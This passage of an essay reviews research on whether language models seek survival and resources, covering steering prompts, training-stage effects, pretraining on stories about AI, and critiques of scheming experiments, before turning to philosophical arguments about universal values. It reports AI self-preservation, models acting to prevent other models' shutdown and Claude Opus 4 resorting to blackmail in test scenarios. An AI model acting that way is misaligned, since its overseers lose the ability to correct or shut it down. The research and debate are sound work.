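Scores on this test depend heavily on the instructions in the prompt. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added one of two short passages to the end of each scenario. One told the model to put its objective first and preserve its ability to act, and the other told it to be transparent and accept human control. With the first passage, 81.69 per cent of responses from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model counted as convergent, compared with 2.82 per cent with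 the second. The model was mostly following instructions, so neither figure shows what it would seek without them.

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used the same scenarios to test whether reinforcement learning makes a model more inclined towards these behaviours. They examined 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think from different stages of its training. The last stage rewarded the model for answers that a computer could check, such as solutions to mathematics and programming problems.

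| Stage of training | Share of responses judged convergent |
|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferred answers | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

Reinforcement learning didn't steadily increase the behaviour, and the final version showed less of it than the first. The peak is the least certain part of the result, because a second judging model agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of the responses at step 200, compared with 88 per cent for the final version. Gupta and colleagues tested a different kind of misbehaviour and found that the measured rate for identical responses ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent, depending on the judging model and how they treated borderline scores.

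This is also a weak test of the theory, because a model rewarded for solving separate maths problems gains nothing during training from surviving or gathering resources. If models seek survival and resources as means to their goals, training on long tasks in which an agent can lose its tools or be interrupted should have a larger effect.

### Changing what models read about AI

The most direct way to test for imitation is to change the training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on similar text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents about AI systems, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

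The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of short scenarios. The bad action, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, was always one that would help with many goals. The scenarios came in two sets, and the invented documents covered situations like those in only one of them.

| Training text | Bad choices, with matching documents | Bad choices, without matching documents |
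|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The bad actions were equally useful to all four models, so this experiment is good evidence that portrayals of AI affect a model's choices. The differences also persisted after further training. When both were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

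The evidence that stories about bad AI make models behave worse is weaker than the evidence that stories about good AI make them behave better. A model choosing at random would choose badly 50 per cent of the time, so 45 and 51 per cent are both close to chance. The documents about badly behaved AI also had no effect on the second set of questions. After further training, the model trained on them made fewer bad choices than the model trained on ordinary text.

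Even with discussion of AI removed, the training text still contained people who wanted to live, hid their mistakes and competed for money. The models' remaining bad choices could come from imitating these people, from guessing, or from some grasp of what would be useful. The models were also small and only answered multiple-choice questions. Larger models that act over many steps may depend less on familiar stories.

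According to Fortune (2026), researchers at the University of California found that AI models sometimes act to prevent the shutdown of other models. They may be imitating people, since human writing is full of people who protect their families, friends and even strangers. Self-interest would explain the result only if the protected models were useful to the models protecting them.

### The comparison with ape-language research

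Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, has repeated mistakes from the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers taught sign language to apes and became convinced that the animals were using real language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, many people thought she had invented a new phrase.

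The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar results from his own chimpanzee, Nim. But when he studied recordings and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and mostly repeated requests for an orange. Nim might have learned only that making many signs eventually brought food.

Summerfield and colleagues criticize the AI research for relying too much on striking anecdotes, often lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing models in language that assumes they have beliefs and intentions. They suggest comparing shutdown experiments with a harmless one, in which a model has instructions to recommend one dessert and information that another is better. The model might waver between the two desserts. If it wavers just as much between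 finishing a task and shutting down, the result does not depend on the alarming subject matter.

They also object to fictional scenarios that leave a harmful act as the only way to reach a goal. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) raises the same objection to Aengus Lynch and colleagues' experiment on 16 models. It rates the evidence for self-preservation from that experiment and one other as "weak positive", and concludes that the evidence can't yet distinguish instrumental reasoning from simpler patterns that the scenarios trigger.

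If a developer says that a model never resists shutdown, one clear case refutes the claim, however contrived the scenario. This is a good defence of experiments that look for failures, but a single case doesn't show how often a model would resist in ordinary use, or why.

Another answer is that words like "wants" and "believes" may describe the character a model plays, even if they don't describe the underlying program. Summerfield and colleagues compare models to actors, who don't become criminals by playing gangsters. But users mostly deal with the same character, a helpful assistant, whose goals help predict what the model will do. Zhang and colleagues add that an agent playing a character with a survival instinct can still do real harm once it has tools. Behaviour that imitates people can therefore be dangerous, but the imitation is a reason not to treat that behaviour as support for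 claims about all agents.

Some evidence also counts against the idea that models misbehave only because they are playing along with a test. Zhang and colleagues report that, in Lynch and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the trials where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was being evaluated. The model wasn't assigned these beliefs at random, so something else might explain both the belief and the blackmail. But if recognising a test encouraged blackmail, one would expect more of it, not less, in the trials where the model said it was being evaluated.

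*Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts that many experiments have been unrealistic and lacked hypotheses, and proposes tracking incidents in real use. That would help establish how often such behaviour occurs, but would be less useful for finding its cause, because nobody can rerun an incident with one feature changed.

The criticism that experiments lack controls applies less to the newer ones. Google DeepMind's researchers removed the conflict between instructions, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues made the shortcut useless, and Zhang and colleagues replaced the agent with an ordinary tool. This last comparison is close to the dessert test, and it weakened the case for self-interest in that scenario.

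### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these experiments independently varies the agent's final goal, the usefulness of survival and the human-like framing. Suppose researchers train several copies of a model to pursue different goals, such as sorting records, reducing electricity use and composing puzzles. They tell each agent that it can stay on or let another system replace it, and that its operators will accept either choice. This avoids both conflicting instructions and an order so clear that every agent obeys it.

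The researchers then vary whether the replacement would achieve the agent's goal less well than the agent, equally well or better. They also describe the choice in two ways, either as the agent dying and a rival taking its place or as one process ending and another starting. The facts about the replacement are the same in both descriptions.

| Explanation | Worse replacement | Equally good replacement | Better replacement | Effect of human-like wording |
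|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means-end reasoning | Stays on | No preference | Accepts replacement | None |
| Survival as a final goal | Stays on | Stays on | Stays on, unless its other goal matters more | Little or none |
| Habit of finishing its own tasks | Stays on | Stays on | Stays on | Little or none |
| Imitation of stories about survival | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording | Large |

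The researchers could distinguish a habit from a final goal of survival by repeating the choice after the agent has finished its work. The goal should still favour staying on, while the habit should have no effect. They could study resources the same way, by offering the agent extra computing power that would help with its goal, make no difference or hinder it.

The experiment has 18 conditions, which combine three goals, three kinds of replacement and two descriptions. Researchers would need about 435 trials per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between a 5 per cent rate and a 10 per cent rate at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That is about 7,800 trials per model, more than Zhang and colleagues ran for all 15 of their models combined. Detecting larger differences would take far fewer trials, as would comparisons that combine several conditions.

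The most informative result would be that the agents' preference between surviving and being replaced depends on the quality of the replacement, for every goal and whatever the wording. Survival would then be a means for these agents, and convergent across the goals tested. The model might still have learned this reasoning from people. To check, researchers could repeat the experiment with models trained on filtered text and with reinforcement learners trained without any text. Testing goals that no human character has would also help, because a model would have fewer stories to copy.

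## Does being useful to every agent make a value worth holding for its own sake?

Roko thought that people should adopt widely shared means as final values, because these seemed more objective than human tastes. For example, if most agents would use creativity as a means, he thought people should want it for its own sake. He preferred such values to the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people commonly consider good in themselves, such as life, health, pleasure and knowledge.

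### Means without an end

Yudkowsky replied that a means loses its point when separated from its end. Travel is useful to nearly every agent, but someone who made it a final value for that reason would have reason to drive around with no destination. People rarely make this mistake in their own plans. As Yudkowsky remarks in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, they usually don't drive to the supermarket if they know the chocolate is gone. He finds that they get confused when they discuss goals in the abstract.

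He also accused Roko of counting the same benefit twice. Suppose the earlier paperclip machine has only a 30 per cent chance of success if it tries to build a second generator. Building first then yields 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 50 = 95 clips on average, compared with 100 for making clips right away, so the machine should skip the generator. Suppose it also treats a working second generator as worth 40 clips in itself. Building first is then worth 95 + 0.3 × 40 = 107, so the machine builds, and on average it makes fewer clips. The 95 already included everything the generator could do for clip production, so the added value counts that benefit again. The machine would even have a reason to build a generator on the last day of the month, when it would be too late to use the generator.

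A limited agent can benefit from treating a means as an end. A simulated bird rewarded for novelty found more worms, because the reward made up for its poor memory. But the researchers chose that reward because it helped the bird eat. Roko, by contrast, wanted people to adopt values because most agents would find them useful, whether or not adopting them served any other purpose.

### Who cares what most agents do?

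A paperclip maximiser can agree that most agents find travel useful and still see no reason to want it for its own sake. Yudkowsky also replied that "most agents do this" persuades only an agent that already cares whether a value is widely shared.

He compared Roko to the Pebblesorters, an imaginary people who care only about building heaps with a prime number of pebbles. For them, the fact that 91 is 13 times 7 is a decisive reason not to build a heap of 91. Whether a heap's number is prime has the same answer whoever asks, and so does how much health there is in a region, once somebody has defined health. Objectivity of this kind therefore doesn't favour Roko's values over Frankena's.

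Roko's question is harder to answer objectively than the Pebblesorters', because the answer depends on how much weight we give each agent and how we describe its options. In the earlier example, the machine that could switch itself off or paint a room usually stayed on under one description of its outcomes and usually switched off under another. Someone who took final values from the majority would have to value staying on under the first description and switching off under the second.

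One commenter defended universal values by comparing them to arithmetic. A broken calculator doesn't disprove arithmetic, and a moral standard could likewise apply to agents that will never accept it. This is a fair answer to the claim that one dissenting mind refutes a moral theory. But it doesn't help Roko, because agreement among agents can't be evidence for a standard if disagreement among them isn't evidence against it.

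Carl gives the example of one agent that wants pleasure and another that wants suffering. Suppose each unit of resources lets its owner produce one unit of what it wants, and each agent counts the other's output as a loss. If the first agent has 5 units and the second has 2, the first is ahead by 3. If both have 10, neither is ahead. The first agent would therefore prefer the 5–2 split, even though the two agents have 7 units between them instead of 20. Anyone who adopts "resources" as a final value has to decide whose resources to value, and the fact that both agents find resources useful doesn't settle this.

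Roko at first rejected Yudkowsky's test for objectivity. As he understood it, a moral theory was objectively right only if every possible computer program would agree with it. No theory could pass, because some possible program answers "I disagree" to everything. He thought that other criteria, "rooted in reality itself", might single out certain systems of values.

He later accepted most of the criticism. He agreed that finding universality compelling is itself a preference, which one could reject, and he called the concept of objective morality nonsense. He still thought the idea of an "objectively canonical" system of values could probably be saved, but asked who would care. He also defended the exercise because it had given a common transhumanist theme a concrete form that people could criticise. He had already said he didn't want to write such new ideas into an AI's goals, because he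 considered that far too dangerous.

### Gewirth's argument from agency

Some philosophers have tried to show that every agent is already committed to certain values, whatever it wants. If they were right, it wouldn't matter whether an agent cared about universality. Alan Gewirth made the best-known argument of this kind in 1978. White writes in *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights* that the argument attracted a great deal of attention until 2000 and very little afterwards.

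Gewirth starts from the idea that agents consider their purposes good, but only in the sense of worth achieving. A burglar thinks this about burglary. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains, the agent must then reason roughly as follows:

1. I act voluntarily for a purpose that I consider good.
2. I need freedom and well-being to succeed in any of my purposes, so they are necessary goods for me.
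3. I must have freedom and well-being.
4. Other people should not interfere with my having them.
5. I have rights to freedom and well-being.
6. I claim these rights simply because I am an agent with purposes, so I must accept that all agents have them.

Gewirth concludes that everyone should respect their own freedom and well-being and that of the people their actions affect. He calls this the Principle of Generic Consistency. Philosophers often hold that no statement about what ought to be follows from facts alone. Gewirth tries to avoid this problem by starting with judgments that agents make about their own actions. So he claims only that a rational agent would contradict itself by denying that all agents have rights, not that he can prove directly that they have them.

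Unlike Roko, Gewirth doesn't ask anyone to value a means for its own sake. But step 2 is a claim about instrumental values, with the same weaknesses as other such claims. He defines freedom as controlling one's behaviour through informed and unforced choices. Well-being includes life, health and food, protection from theft and broken promises, and things that increase an agent's abilities, such as education, wealth, self-esteem and courage. Gallow's milk-delivering agent has no use for an education, and it isn't clear why a paperclip maximiser would need self-esteem. The list suits people, who have many purposes over a long life, better than it suits agents in general.

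### From needs to rights

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre accepted that rational agents need some freedom and well-being, but he denied that this commits them to claiming a right. If someone has a right to something, other people ought not to interfere, but that doesn't follow from her needing it, even if everyone needs it. MacIntyre also argued that rights depend on social rules that not every society has had. Claiming a right without such rules would be like presenting a cheque in a society that had no money. R. M. Hare, a contributor to the critical essay collection *Gewirth's Ethical Rationalism*, similarly objected that an agent's wanting something doesn't automatically oblige other people to do it.

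Chess shows why this objection is strong. A player must protect her king to win, but she doesn't think her opponent ought to leave it alone. She also attacks his king, knowing that he needs to protect it too. She isn't contradicting herself, because "I must protect my king" describes what her goal requires, not what anyone owes her. If step 5 describes only what an agent's goals require, then step 6 shows only that every agent has a reason to protect its own freedom.

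Gewirth's supporters answer that an agent who claims no right would be accepting the loss of something it can't do without. Deryck Beyleveld, who wrote a book defending the argument, holds that an agent must oppose any interference with what it needs in order to act, and so must consider that it has a right to what it needs. But an agent can resist a loss without claiming a right to be spared it, just as a chess player opposes every attack on her king without thinking that her opponent is doing anything wrong.

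Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, translated the argument into a formal language and checked it by computer. The program can verify the whole proof in under a second, but they had to add premises that Gewirth had left out:

- If something is possible, and necessarily good from an agent's point of view, it ought to be realised.
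- If something ought to be so, it ought to be possible.
- Somebody interferes with a state of affairs if and only if it can't come about. Taken literally, this means that if an incurable disease makes an agent's well-being impossible, somebody is interfering with it.

The premise about goodness contains the step that MacIntyre and Hare reject. In the formal language, "ought" applies to a state of affairs and doesn't specify who has the obligation. The proof can therefore move from an agent's reason to pursue its own freedom to a general requirement that the agent be free, and from there to a duty on everyone else not to interfere. A paperclip maximiser could accept that it has a reason to pursue its own freedom without accepting that anyone else has a duty. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say they don't aim to defend Gewirth's theory. Their proof makes it easier to see which premise a critic should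 deny.

*Safety without alignment* (2023) proposes using Gewirth's principle to make artificial general intelligence safe. If the argument is sound, it applies to any agent that acts with a purpose and reasons rationally. But it would establish only what a consistent agent has to accept. An agent could be excellent at planning and still hold inconsistent beliefs about rights, or accept the conclusion and give it no weight when choosing what to do. Gewirth's argument therefore wouldn't refute Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is about skill at planning.

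### Korsgaard's constitutivism

Christine Korsgaard takes a related approach called constitutivism. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) describes a constitutivist theory as one that grounds the norms for a kind of thing in the nature of that thing. For example, a house is meant to provide shelter, so a house with a leaking roof is a bad house even without a separate rule against leaks. Constitutivists hope to find standards for actions in a similar way, by asking what makes something an action.

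Korsgaard's project is more ambitious than Rawls's defence of his primary goods because she builds on Kant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* contrasts Kant's ethics, which makes claims about the nature of moral truth, with Rawls's later political theory, which takes no position on which moral view is correct.

Korsgaard begins with the fact that people can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. To answer, a person needs some idea of who they are, perhaps a parent, a friend or a scientist, that makes some considerations count as reasons. They can give up any one of these identities, but without any of them they would have no reason to do anything. Korsgaard infers that anyone who values anything must also value their own humanity, meaning their capacity to choose ends for reasons. She also argues that reasons are by nature shared between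 people, so each person must value humanity in others too.

In later work, Korsgaard describes action as "self-constitution". People have many competing impulses, and by acting on a principle, each person makes themselves into a single agent who is the author of what they do. She thinks only certain principles can achieve this, including Kant's requirement to act only on principles that one could will as a law for everyone. In her view, someone who acts on other principles is acting badly, just as a leaking house is a bad house.

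Korsgaard's move from valuing one's own humanity to valuing other people's is open to much the same doubt as Gewirth's move from needs to rights. Her argument also assumes an agent that questions its own desires. A paperclip maximiser can compare plans very well without asking whether it should want paperclips. It is an agent in the sense used for instrumental convergence, but perhaps not in Korsgaard's sense.

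### Why be an agent?

In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) argued that constitutivism would fail even if Korsgaard were right about what agency involves. He imagined a "shmagent", a being very similar to an agent but without the aim supposedly essential to agency. If Korsgaard tells the shmagent that it can't act without aiming at self-constitution, it can reply, "but why should I act?"

Philosophers often explain the objection with chess. Someone who moves a bishop along a row instead of a diagonal is no longer playing chess, but she may be happy to play a similar game called "shmess". The rules of chess give her no reason to stop unless she has a reason to play chess. Enoch thinks the standards of agency likewise have authority only if there is a reason to be an agent, and those standards can't supply that reason. Yudkowsky's reply to Roko is similar, since both concern a fact about agents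 that is supposed to guide someone who may not care about it.

Enoch returned to the subject in 2011 in *Shmagency revisited*, where he wrote that constitutivism seemed to be gaining ground, mostly because of the influence of Korsgaard and David Velleman. Its defenders have answered him in several ways.

Some say that agency, unlike a game of chess, is inescapable, because a person who asks why she should be an agent is already acting as one by looking for reasons and deciding what to do. They are right, but this doesn't explain why she should meet the standards of agency. A prisoner whose guards force him to play chess can still wonder whether he has any reason to try to win. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that both sides of this debate misunderstand where the authority of agency's standards comes from, and therefore greatly overestimate the force of this objection.

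*Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* rejects Enoch's demand for a reason to be an agent. It argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if they had no reason to be agents. This is plausible, because someone who had no reason to become a parent can still have reasons to feed her child. But those reasons come from the child's needs, not just from the meaning of "parent". A constitutivist still has to explain why the nature of agency gives agents reasons, rather than only describing how they behave.

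Constitutivists also have to choose how much to include in their definition of agency. If an agent is anything that chooses suitable means to its goals, every capable planner is one, but the only standards that follow are about choosing means, and a paperclip maximiser can meet those perfectly. If agency also requires reflection and self-constitution, moral standards might follow, but a paperclip maximiser could then agree that it was a shmagent, not an agent in that sense, and go on making paperclips.
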